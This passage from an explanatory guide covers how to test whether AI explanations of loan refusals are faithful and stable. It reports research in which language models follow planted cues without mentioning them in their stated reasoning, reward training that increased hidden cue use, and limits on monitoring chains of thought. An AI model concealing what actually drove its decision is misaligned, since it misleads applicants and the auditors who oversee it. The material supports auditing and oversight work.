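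Removing the late payment, then income, then debt now gives scores of 0.70, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10, and a deletion area of 0.25. This ranking was the worst before, but it now beats the ranking debt, income, late payment, whose area is still 0.30. The model does return 0.05 for the altered file, but that score reflects a gap in the data and is not evidence about late payments.

A score that falls and then rises again, as here, is a warning sign but does not prove that the file was unrealistic. *CID* (2025), which proposes an importance measure based on counterfactuals, notes that interactions, correlations and other non-linear behaviour can also produce this pattern. The evaluator should look at the altered files and count how many resemble real ones.

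### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The evaluator removes the features that an explanation ranks highest from the training and test data, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls. The incomplete test inputs now resemble the data the model was trained on. A larger fall suggests that the removed features were more useful for prediction.

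But the new model is not the one that refused the loan. Suppose the bank's files also record monthly repayments, which its model ignores but which nearly always reveal high debt. If the bank removes the debt column, a retrained model can use the repayments and stay almost as accurate. The evaluator would conclude that debt was unimportant, even though it helped cause the refusal. ROAR is better suited to comparing methods on a whole data set than to checking one letter. It also takes a lot of computation, because comparing four methods at five levels of removal requires training twenty new models.

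### Models with known reasons

An evaluator can also build a model whose workings are known, run the explanation method on it, and check the explanation against those workings. *XAI-Units* (2025) offers a benchmark of this kind, based on the unit tests programmers use to check small pieces of software. The loan formula could serve as one such test, because its exact Shapley values are already known.

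Setting the model's weights by hand is safer than training it on artificial data, because a trained model may learn a different rule from the one that produced the data. Even with hand-set weights, the correct explanation depends on the question being asked. In the earlier example with features A and B, A is a sufficient reason, while Shapley values give all the credit to B. An evaluator who uses either as the standard therefore decides in advance which method will score better.

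An explanation method that works on a toy model may not work on a large one, but a failure on a toy model is informative because little besides the method could have caused it. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that Shapley values and LIME cannot reliably detect locally important features even when the features are independent and the calculations are exact, so more computing power would not fix the problem.

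### Disagreement between methods and between metrics

The comparison mentioned earlier, with a median rank correlation below 0.5, comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) by Krishna and colleagues. They also surveyed data scientists, who often settled conflicts between explanation methods with improvised rules.

Explanation methods disagree partly because they are designed differently. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, approximate the model with a simpler function. They differ in the inputs they use and how they measure error, so two of them can disagree without either containing a mistake.

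Faithfulness metrics also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey report earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular metrics correlated only weakly, and the method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked last on another. They recommend using several different metrics and reporting the disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse a ranking by either of the others. The three are therefore not interchangeable measures of one quantity, though the proof does not establish how often reversals happen.

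Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the evaluator must justify a metric by the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice in which US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk by 4 points on the log-odds scale, but neither raises it alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the two omitted factors would lower the risk by 4. If the lender's figure for credit use is wrong, nothing in the notice would lead the applicant to check it.

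Ranking the reasons by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing only one of them then has no effect, so neither would appear in the notice. A bank should therefore choose a metric that matches the claim in its letter. It should test single changes to support "this would have got you the loan", and sufficiency to support "these facts were enough for a refusal".

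### What attributions cannot reveal

Some of these problems would remain even with perfect tests. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the comparison data. It is linear if, in a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

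Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score, and she sees only the attribution. The theorem measures how reliably any rule for reading it gives the right answer in each case, taking the worst result over all the models she considers possible:

worst-case success if the score rises + worst-case success if it falls ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better.

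An attribution can satisfy completeness without showing how the score would change if the input changed. Suppose income is a model's only input, an applicant's score is 0.60 and the average is 0.40. Completeness requires attributions to add up to the difference between her score and the average, so income gets 0.20. One model may give lower scores to people who earn slightly more than she does, and another may give them higher scores. Both can still average 0.40 if they also differ in how they score people whose incomes are far from hers. Her attribution is 0.20 in either case, so she cannot tell from it whether a pay rise would help.

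The theorem assumes, first, that inputs vary continuously near the applicant and that some of the comparison data lies outside the range of changes she is considering. Second, it assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near her and follow simple bent lines elsewhere, as neural networks can. The theorem doesn't cover the loan case, because its inputs are yes-or-no, but it does cover a neural network that takes income and debt in euros.

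Bilodeau and colleagues also found these failures in models trained on real data, not just in specially constructed ones. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, then used attributions to infer in which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as chance.

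*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) summarises the theorem as saying that linear explanations cannot capture very complex models, and calls this unsurprising. The theorem is stronger than this summary suggests, because the models in the proof need only two linear pieces outside the applicant's neighbourhood. *Sum-of-Parts* adds its own impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving attributions to groups of features instead of individual ones.

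### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask more generally whether one explanation reveals anything about how the model treats other inputs. They start with a set F of models that the recipient considers possible. For a model f and an applicant x₀, they define two smaller sets:

F_predict = the models in F that give x₀ the same output as f

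F_explain = the models in F_predict for which the same explanation is also valid

An explanation is informative if the set of models F_explain is less complex than the set F_predict. Complexity here is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best model in a set can match random labels. Each trial picks n random inputs and labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and the best model's match is averaged over many trials. A set that can match any labels places no limits on what the model does elsewhere.

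The loan case illustrates the definition. There are eight kinds of applicant, so 2⁸ = 256 rules for granting or refusing loans are possible. Once the applicant knows that she was refused, 128 remain. The counterfactual "without the high debt you would have got the loan" settles the decision for one more kind of applicant and leaves 64, so it is informative. If debt were an amount in euros, the same sentence would settle the decision for only one of infinitely many amounts.

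As another example, suppose we know that the score is a straight-line function of income. Her score and the slope at her income then determine the whole line. Now suppose the line may also have tiny ripples, such as 0.01 × sin(1000x), where x is income on a scale from 0 to 1. These ripples never move a score by more than 0.01, but they can change the slope by up to 10 in either direction, so the slope at her income is no longer a reliable guide to the overall trend.

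Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other explanations:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP (interventional) | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
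| Anchor without exceptions | – | it covers a positive share of applicants |
| Any counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited |
| Nearest possible counterfactual | – | always, for the models studied |

The proof for SHAP uses the fact that her SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with hers. A tree of unlimited depth can keep these outputs and the average fixed and still give any outputs almost everywhere else.

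Proving that an explanation is locally stable can also help. An explanation is locally stable if, for any two inputs within a radius r of the applicant, it changes by at most δ times the distance between them. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients with this guarantee are informative whenever the model's slopes are limited, even if those slopes could otherwise change abruptly. They do not prove the same for SHAP.

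They conclude that unless a developer asserts that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable, current local explanations reveal nothing tangible. They therefore find it hard to imagine that such methods, in their current form, are appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, including under the AI Act. (Their later proposal, explanation cards, would add some of the missing information.)

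This is convincing for an auditor who wants to infer from a few letters how a bank treats everyone else. It is less convincing for the applicant, because Article 86 entitles her to the main elements of the decision about her, not to a way of predicting decisions about other people. A true statement about her file may be useful to her even if it doesn't show how the model behaves in other cases. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) notes that scholars dispute whether the Act requires these explanation methods.

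The yes-or-no definition is also easy to meet. A tree 30 questions deep counts as limited, although it can have more than a billion end points. Its SHAP values are informative in the formal sense, but the theorem does not show that anyone could learn anything useful from them.

### What the theorems leave open

A bank can still explain its decisions despite both sets of results. Attributions work for linear models, and gradients correctly describe small enough changes. An anchor without exceptions is informative even for very complex models, and so is a sufficient reason that covers a range, such as "income below €20,000 and debt above €30,000". The guarantee fails if the reason fixes an exact income, because it then covers almost nobody.

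The bank can also test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then running the model many times on relevant variations. To find out whether a higher income would help the applicant, the bank can try twenty higher incomes and compare the scores. This is slower than reading one attribution, but it uses the model's actual outputs to answer the applicant's question. The bank still cannot be certain about incomes it did not try.

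### The minimum tests and how to report a failure

A bank that sends explanations to applicants should run at least these tests, and fix the pass marks before it sees the results:

1. **Randomisation**, for every new method and model version.
2. **Models with known reasons**, including some with interactions and correlated features like those in the bank's own data.
3. **Deletion and insertion**, if the explanation ranks features, with two comparison points and random rankings alongside.
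4. **Sufficiency and comprehensiveness**, if it lists reasons, among lists of equal length.
5. **Infidelity**, if it gives numbers, for the changes that a reader would take the numbers to describe.
6. **Direct queries** for every factual claim in every letter, such as "without the high debt you would have got the loan".

The last test matters most to the applicant, and it takes only one run of the model to confirm the score of 0.30. Retraining is worth the effort mainly when a bank or researcher is choosing between methods for a whole data set. Reasons that a language model writes about its own output need different tests.

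A report of a failure should include the model version, the explanation settings, the test and its comparison point, and the number of cases tested and failed. It should also state whether the altered files were realistic, because an unrealistic file may mean the test is at fault. If metrics disagree, the report should list each result separately, since an average would hide the disagreement.

Suppose the invented bank checks 1,000 refusal letters and finds 40 in which it called a late payment decisive, although removing the late payment would not have changed the decision. "96 percent faithful" would be a poor way to report this, because all 40 letters went to people with a late payment on file. The bank should report how many of the letters it checked went to people with a late payment, stop using the sentence that calls it decisive, and send the 40 applicants the correct reasons.

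## When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. If someone asks why it recommended refusing a loan, its answer will usually be fluent and plausible whatever produced the recommendation, because the model learned from large amounts of writing in which people give reasons for decisions. A plausible answer may therefore not be faithful to how the model reached its recommendation.

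Many researchers treat a language model's stated reasoning as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used step-by-step reasoning by language models, and estimated that 244 of them presented the reasoning as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, the share was 38 percent (16 of 42).

### Three uses that need different checks

Suppose the invented bank gives a language model the applicant's file and asks it to reason in writing before it recommends a decision. Specialists call this writing a chain of thought. The model predicts each word from all the words before it, so the reasoning can influence the recommendation and could be evidence of how the model reached it. But the file alone may already have settled the recommendation, in which case the reasoning made no difference.

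Suppose a loan officer asks a model for its reasons only after it has recommended a refusal. Those reasons cannot have caused the recommendation, but they are a claim about the model that the bank can test. If the model gives high debt as the decisive reason, it should recommend a loan when the debt is low.

The bank could also make the decision with its formula and use the language model only to write a paragraph describing the Shapley values (0.20 for income, 0.30 for debt and 0.10 for the late payment). The model is given no information about the formula beyond the table of these values, so its paragraph can be no more faithful to the formula than the table is. The bank can check the paragraph against the table line by line.

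### Inserting a cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of written reasoning in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to the prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The features shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. The later studies that Young reviews follow roughly the same steps:

1. Run the model on a case and record its answer.
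2. Add a cue that points to a different answer, and run the model again.
3. Select the cases in which the answer changed to the one that the cue suggests.
4. Count how many of the selected cases mention the cue in the stated reasons.

disclosure rate = selected cases that mention the cue / all selected cases

Suppose a bank takes 200 files for which the model recommends a loan and adds a note to each saying "The branch manager expects a refusal." The model now recommends refusing 80 of them, and its reasons mention the note in 20 of those 80. The disclosure rate is 20/80, or 25 percent. In the other 60 cases, the reasons may cite income or debt, and readers would not learn about the note from them.

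The 25 percent is too low if some of the 80 answers would have changed anyway. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same file can produce different answers on different runs. As a control, the bank needs to run all 200 files a second time without the note. Suppose the model recommends refusing 30 of them. The note then accounts for only about 50 of the 80 refusals, and if all 20 mentions belong to those 50, the disclosure rate is 40 percent. The bank can correct the rate for the group this way, but it can't tell which individual refusals were due to chance. Loan decisions are especially prone to this problem because they have only two outcomes, so an approval that changes at random always becomes the refusal that the note suggests.

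Random changes are common. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without any cue. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined problems that a model first got wrong and then got right after a hint. A fresh run without the hint solved 59 percent of them.

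### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39 percent of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. The models came to use the hints more, but their reasoning mentioned using them less than 2 percent of the time.

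Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and similar cues. A cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7 percent of them. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, with little relation to the models' size. The kind of cue also mattered:

| Cue added to the question | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
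|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The two cues with the lowest rates are the most similar to what ordinary office files contain, such as a record of an earlier refusal or a colleague's opinion.

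These percentages are less exact than they look. Young had a language model judge whether the reasoning relied on the cue, then compared its verdicts with those of a second procedure that used keywords and a panel of three other models. For the professor's opinion, the first procedure gave 53.9 percent and the second 97.3. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader idea of what counts as acknowledgement. Young also ran each question only once without a cue, so the study did not control for random changes. A bank cannot apply either study's rates to its own system.

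Reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a separate, shorter answer for the user. Young counted keywords and found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only about 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases. The cue was mentioned only in the chain of thought in 55.4 percent of them, and in neither place in 11.8 percent. If the bank bases its letter to an applicant on the answer alone, the letter may leave out an influence that an auditor could find in the chain of thought.

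Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, did correct for chance. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could usually answer, and calculated

excess concealment = share of cases that follow the cue without mentioning it − share that give the cued answer without any cue

In the bank's example this would be 60/200 − 30/200 = 0.15. With simple cues, such as a wrong answer in a tag next to the question, the eleven models ranged from 0.03 to 0.38, with GPT-5.5 the highest. The models that followed cues most often did not conceal them most often, so a bank should report both rates.

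Dhoot and colleagues also studied how these habits arise by comparing four public training stages of one model, OLMo-3. The model followed cues most often after learning from worked examples, but its explanations also mentioned those cues most often at that stage. The next stage, training on preferred answers, made it follow fewer cues but leave a larger share of those it followed unmentioned. Although the study covered only one model family, its results give the bank a reason to repeat its cue tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

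### Reversing the question

Because planted cues are artificial, a model might treat real files differently. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead used 4,834 pairs of opposite questions with no planted cues. One pair asks whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. In each pair, the correct answer to one question is yes and to the other is no.

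Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. For the first question, it correctly reasoned that the river is in the northern hemisphere and the salt flat in the southern. For the second, it dropped this argument and wrote that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Each answer looks reasonable alone, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing them.

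Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one version than on the other, and if the errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type. The rates for these models, all now old, were 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. They acknowledge that they have not established the cause, since the wording of a question might affect which facts a model recalls. They found some evidence against that explanation, because they could partly detect the tendency in the models' internal values before the reasoning began.

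The bank can use the same test without special equipment. It asks the model whether applicant A is a greater risk than applicant B, then whether B is a greater risk than A, and has someone compare the two sets of reasons.

### Editing the reasoning

Other tests change a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. They go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tried four edits on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

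| Edit | Purpose | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for the answer | To see whether the answer was settled before the reasoning ended | The full reasoning changed over 60% of answers to algebra problems, but under 10% in three sets of science questions |
| Put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue | To see whether the answer follows the text | Much the same ranking of the tasks |
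| Replace the reasoning with rows of dots | To see whether the extra computing time is what helps | No gain in accuracy |
| Reword the reasoning | To see whether the exact wording carries hidden information | Similar accuracy |

Larger models relied less on their written reasoning in most of these tasks. Lanham and colleagues suggest that models rely on it more when they would struggle to answer without it.

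Suppose the invented bank's language model writes: "Her income is low. Her debt is high. The bank refuses people with both." If the model still recommends refusal after the bank deletes all three sentences, they were not necessary for the recommendation, though they could still be true. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning can be faithful even when the conclusion came first.

Inserting a mistake can give an equally ambiguous result. If the bank changes the second sentence to "Her debt is low" and the model still recommends refusal, the recommendation may not depend on the written reasoning, or the model may have taken the correct debt from the file. A more exact test specifies in advance what the new answer should be. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses interventions that each have a known target answer, and compares the results with those of ordinary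 text editing on the same items. The bank could have the model add up the risk score in writing, and could then delete the 0.20 for the interaction. Only a new total of 0.50 would show that the model had used the edited step.

### Whether leaving out a cue makes the reasons unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the cue test counts incomplete reasons as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of what happens in a large model. They tested three small models, and the cue test classified at least 80 percent of the reasoning as unfaithful in every setting. When they replaced that reasoning with dots, more than 20 percent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 percent changed in one, so some of that reasoning had affected the answers even though it did not mention the cue.

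They also generated 128 answers to each question and calculated the probability that at least one of several attempts would mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's suggestion, this probability was close to 0.9 for one model with 16 attempts. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. However, extra attempts made little difference when the cue was in metadata or in the layout of the examples.

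The objection is fair as a point about definitions, but it does not help the applicant much. A model that mentions a cue in 13 percent of its drafts has an 89 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent drafts, but she receives only one letter. If the branch manager's note decided her case, a letter about her debts misleads her, whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

METR makes a stronger case for written reasoning. It argues that a model uses its chain of thought as a scratchpad for difficult tasks, so the reasoning should be informative when a task requires one. METR gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were too complicated for the models to use without writing out intermediate steps. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed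 the steps nor mentioned the clue. Another language model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the others.

METR calls this standard relaxed faithfulness. In one of its examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". An explanation that attributes the multiplication to a dream, and then works through to 23, meets the relaxed standard because it shows every step. That is enough for detecting that a model is using a clue. But a refusal letter that showed every calculation and described the manager's note as "overall profile" would also meet the standard, while hiding the one thing the applicant might want to contest.

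Dhoot and colleagues' results support METR's main point. When a cue required calculation, most models followed it without disclosing it barely more often than would be expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complicated cues, but nearly always disclosed them. The experiment does not show whether models failed to work out a cue or were less inclined to follow it. How difficult a cue is also depends on the model. Most of the eleven needed written steps to multiply large numbers, while Opus 4.8 hardly needed them.

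The argument is weakest for the decisions that matter here. METR warns that simple influences, such as protected characteristics in a résumé review, may leave no trace in the reasoning. Combining a low income with a high debt is also simple, and a model that can do it in one step does not need to write it down. The same is true of a prejudice about a surname or a postcode. A bank also cannot assume that newer models will be easier to check. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than those of its earlier models.

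### Changing a fact that the explanation cites

Reasons that a model gives after its decision can still be useful if they predict its behaviour. The most direct test is to ask the model for a counterfactual, a change to the input that would reverse its prediction, and then check whether the prediction reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts the explanation as faithful if it does. The study separately assesses whether the change is small and whether it involves the evidence that people consider relevant.

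A broader measure is simulatability gain, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses to argue that models' explanations of themselves do carry information. Other models try to predict what the first model will answer in related cases, with and without its explanation:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose the bank's language model makes the same decisions as the loan formula. Someone who knows only that the applicant was refused might guess that the bank refuses anyone with at least two of her three problems. That guess gives the correct decision for five of the seven other kinds of applicant. Given the explanation "we refuse people with both a low income and high debt", the person would predict all seven correctly, a gain of 2/7, or 0.29. Given "we refuse people with a late payment", they would predict only three correctly, so the gain is −0.29.

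*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that self-explanations improved predictions by both human readers and language models acting as judges. The size of the improvement depended on how the researchers constructed the related cases. The average improvement is also weak evidence about any one letter, because many of the explanations included in the average may be misleading.

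A language model's stated reasons can also be compared with feature attributions. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) asks language models whether each feature has a positive, negative or neutral effect in financial classification tasks, and compares their answers with SHAP values. This requires running the language model many times, and a mismatch does not show whether the model's answer or the SHAP value is wrong.

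Every test of this kind has to allow for chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, and that asking for an explanation can itself make a model's predictions worse. The bank should therefore run the original and the altered file perhaps twenty times each, with exactly the prompt it uses for real applicants.

### Evidence from inside the model

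The tests so far use only text. Researchers with access to a model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation on one prompt as a chain of intermediate steps. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, as Willison notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. In the paper's arithmetic example, the model's account of how it had added two numbers differed from the computation in the graph. Reading the account alone would not have revealed this, because the answer was right and the method it described was sensible.

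The graph may also be unfaithful, because it traces a replacement model in which the researchers have swapped parts of the original for more interpretable components. The replacement only approximates the original, so the graph may include steps that the original doesn't perform.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They use their tool, the Jacobian lens, to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. According to Bownds's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures the average causal effect of each internal activation on later output across many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a limited set of representations is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing happens outside it. In their commentary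 *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache place this set in a band of the model's middle layers.

The finding suggests one reason why an explanation that looks honest can be incomplete. An influence that never enters the reportable set may affect the answer even though the model cannot describe it. The finding does not provide a way to certify a letter, because the lens relies on averages over many contexts and the applicant needs to know about one file. A concept that the model could report also may not have decided her case.

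In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to improve models' explanations by training them on tens of thousands of examples produced with existing interpretability methods. One task was to describe how particular pieces of the input influenced the output, which is close to what a loan applicant wants to know. The trained models could also answer some new questions. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. But a model trained this way can also learn the interpretability methods' mistakes.

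Internal measurements have not yet shown what it means when a model's reasoning mentions a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared such mentions with a measure of the cue's causal effect inside the model. Across 30 usable pieces of reasoning, the correlation was practically zero (0.006). In the nine cases where the cue had changed the answer, it was 0.58, but with so few cases that could easily be chance.

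All this work requires access to activations. A bank that sends files to a supplier's language model over the internet usually lacks that access, so it has to rely on tests that use only text.

### Checking text that narrates an attribution

When the formula decides and the language model only writes the letter, checking is much easier. *How good is my story?* (2024) proposed an early method in which a second language model extracts the factual claims from the narrative. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) builds on this by extracting each feature's rank, the direction of its effect and its value in the person's file. It then compares these with the original SHAP table and sends any errors back to the writing model for correction.

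Suppose the invented bank's draft reads, "Your late payment was the most important factor, followed by your debt and your income." The table ranks debt first, income second and the late payment third, so all three ranks in the draft are wrong. The directions are right, since each fact raised the score.

Another draft might read: "Your high debt mattered most, then your low income, then your late payment. With an adequate income your score would have been 0.50." This passes the comparison on rank, direction and value, but the last sentence is wrong because it presents a Shapley value as the effect of a change. The true score would be 0.40. The bank cannot find this mistake by comparing the text with the table, which contains no counterfactuals, so it has to run the formula.

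The writing model can also add information that was never in the table. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studies whether narratives differ between social groups. The credit models in such a test have no access to protected characteristics, so any mention of them must come from the language model. The paper also describes how language models may reverse the direction of an effect that seems counterintuitive, and might do this more often for some groups than for others. The bank can check for this by sending the writing model the same table with different names and ages. Withholding such details from the model is safer still.

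### Checking and labelling the letter

The bank should first decide which system made the decision. If it was the formula, the safest letter consists of fixed sentences that software selects according to the result, and a language model adds little except a friendlier tone. If the bank uses a language model anyway, it should compare every claim about rank, direction and value with the table, run the formula to check every claim about what would have happened, and delete any cause or characteristic that appears in neither the table nor the formula. A second language model can extract the claims, but ordinary software should do the comparison, and an officer should read a sample of the letters. If a draft fails twice, the bank should send the fixed sentences instead.

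If the language model itself recommended the refusal, the bank should find the reasons for its letter by experiment rather than copy the model's reasoning. For example, the model might recommend refusal in 19 of 20 runs on the applicant's real file, in 2 of 20 with low debt, in 1 of 20 with an adequate income, and in 19 of 20 without the late payment. The letter can then name debt and income as decisive and leave out the late payment, whatever the model wrote about it. The bank also needs to run cue tests on each version of the model, with cues that could plausibly occur in its files, such as a colleague's opinion, an earlier refusal or a foreign surname. If a surname changes the recommendations, the bank has a reason to stop using the model, even if the model's reasoning always mentions the surname.

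The label should state who wrote the text, what it is based on and who checked it. For a letter based on the formula, it could read: "A language model drafted this letter from the results of our scoring system. We checked each reason against those results." For a letter based on repeated runs: "An AI system recommended this decision. We identified these reasons by changing your details and running the system again." The chain of thought belongs in the auditor's file under a heading such as "Text produced before the recommendation; influence on the recommendation not established". A heading like "The model's reasoning" would imply a link to the decision that the bank has not established. A letter that names the wrong cause should not go out under any label.

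## Measuring and improving stability

The hypothetical bank's software gave the applicant one counterfactual on Monday and another on Tuesday because its search for counterfactuals was random. Both were true, so no test of faithfulness would have caught the difference. An explanation can also change because of a trivial edit to the applicant's file, an update to the model, or the use of a different but equally accurate model. These causes have different remedies, so the bank needs a test for each.

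| Source of change | What the bank varies | What it holds fixed | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The random seed | Model, file, settings | The reasons from repeated runs |
| Small input changes | Details that should not matter, such as a rounded income | Model, settings, seed | The reasons before and after, where the score barely moves |
| Equally accurate models | The training run | File, explanation settings | The reasons from models with similar accuracy |
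| Model updates | The model version | Advice in letters already sent | Whether the advice still leads to a loan |

The bank should test the random seed first, because chance also affects the other three tests. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares the variation caused by the model with that caused by the explanation method. The bank could do the same by training ten models and explaining each file ten times with each. If the reasons vary as much within one model as between models, retraining is not the main cause of the variation.

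### Three measures of change

Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in an attribution φ for any file x′ within a distance r of the applicant's file x:

maximum sensitivity = max over x′ of Σ |φᵢ(x′) − φᵢ(x)|

Suppose the bank counts a monthly income below €2,000 as low, and the applicant earns €1,995. With €5 more, her Shapley values would change from 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0, 0.20 and 0.10. Her maximum sensitivity within €10 is therefore 0.30. But her score would also fall by 0.30, from 0.70 to 0.40, and Shapley values must add up to the difference between her score and the comparison applicant's. The model's sharp income limit caused the jump, and a faithful explanation had to reflect it. Evaluators should therefore report the change in score alongside maximum sensitivity. For complex models, they can try only some of the nearby files, so the true maximum may be higher than they find.

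Rank agreement is the share of the top k positions that have the same feature in both explanations. If one run ranks debt, income and late payment in that order, and another swaps debt and income, rank agreement for the top three is 1/3.

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the top reason changes. It can be high even when the scores in the explanation hardly change. If the score for debt falls from 0.26 to 0.24 while the score for income rises from 0.24 to 0.26, the Euclidean distance between the explanations is below 0.03, but the letter now starts with a different reason. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that this distance can understate instability in this way. It also found that repeated runs disagreed even about predictions the model made with high confidence.

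A bank that blames a late payment in every letter would get perfect results on all three measures (a maximum sensitivity of 0, a rank agreement of 1 and a flip rate of 0), even though its letters would be false. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a true and stable explanation can be trivial. The bank should first reject methods that fail its faithfulness tests, then compare the rest on stability.

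### How certain a flip rate is

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a complex model and explains 1,000 refusals twice each, with different seeds. The top reason changes in 60 of them, a flip rate of 6 percent. Wilson's formula for proportions gives a range for the underlying rate:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.06, n = 1,000 and z = 1.96, the 95 percent interval runs from about 4.7 to 7.6 percent. Six changes in 100 files would also give 6 percent, but with a wider interval, from 2.8 to 12.5 percent. The formula assumes independent cases, so the bank needs 1,000 different files. Explaining ten files 100 times each would reveal much less about its other customers.

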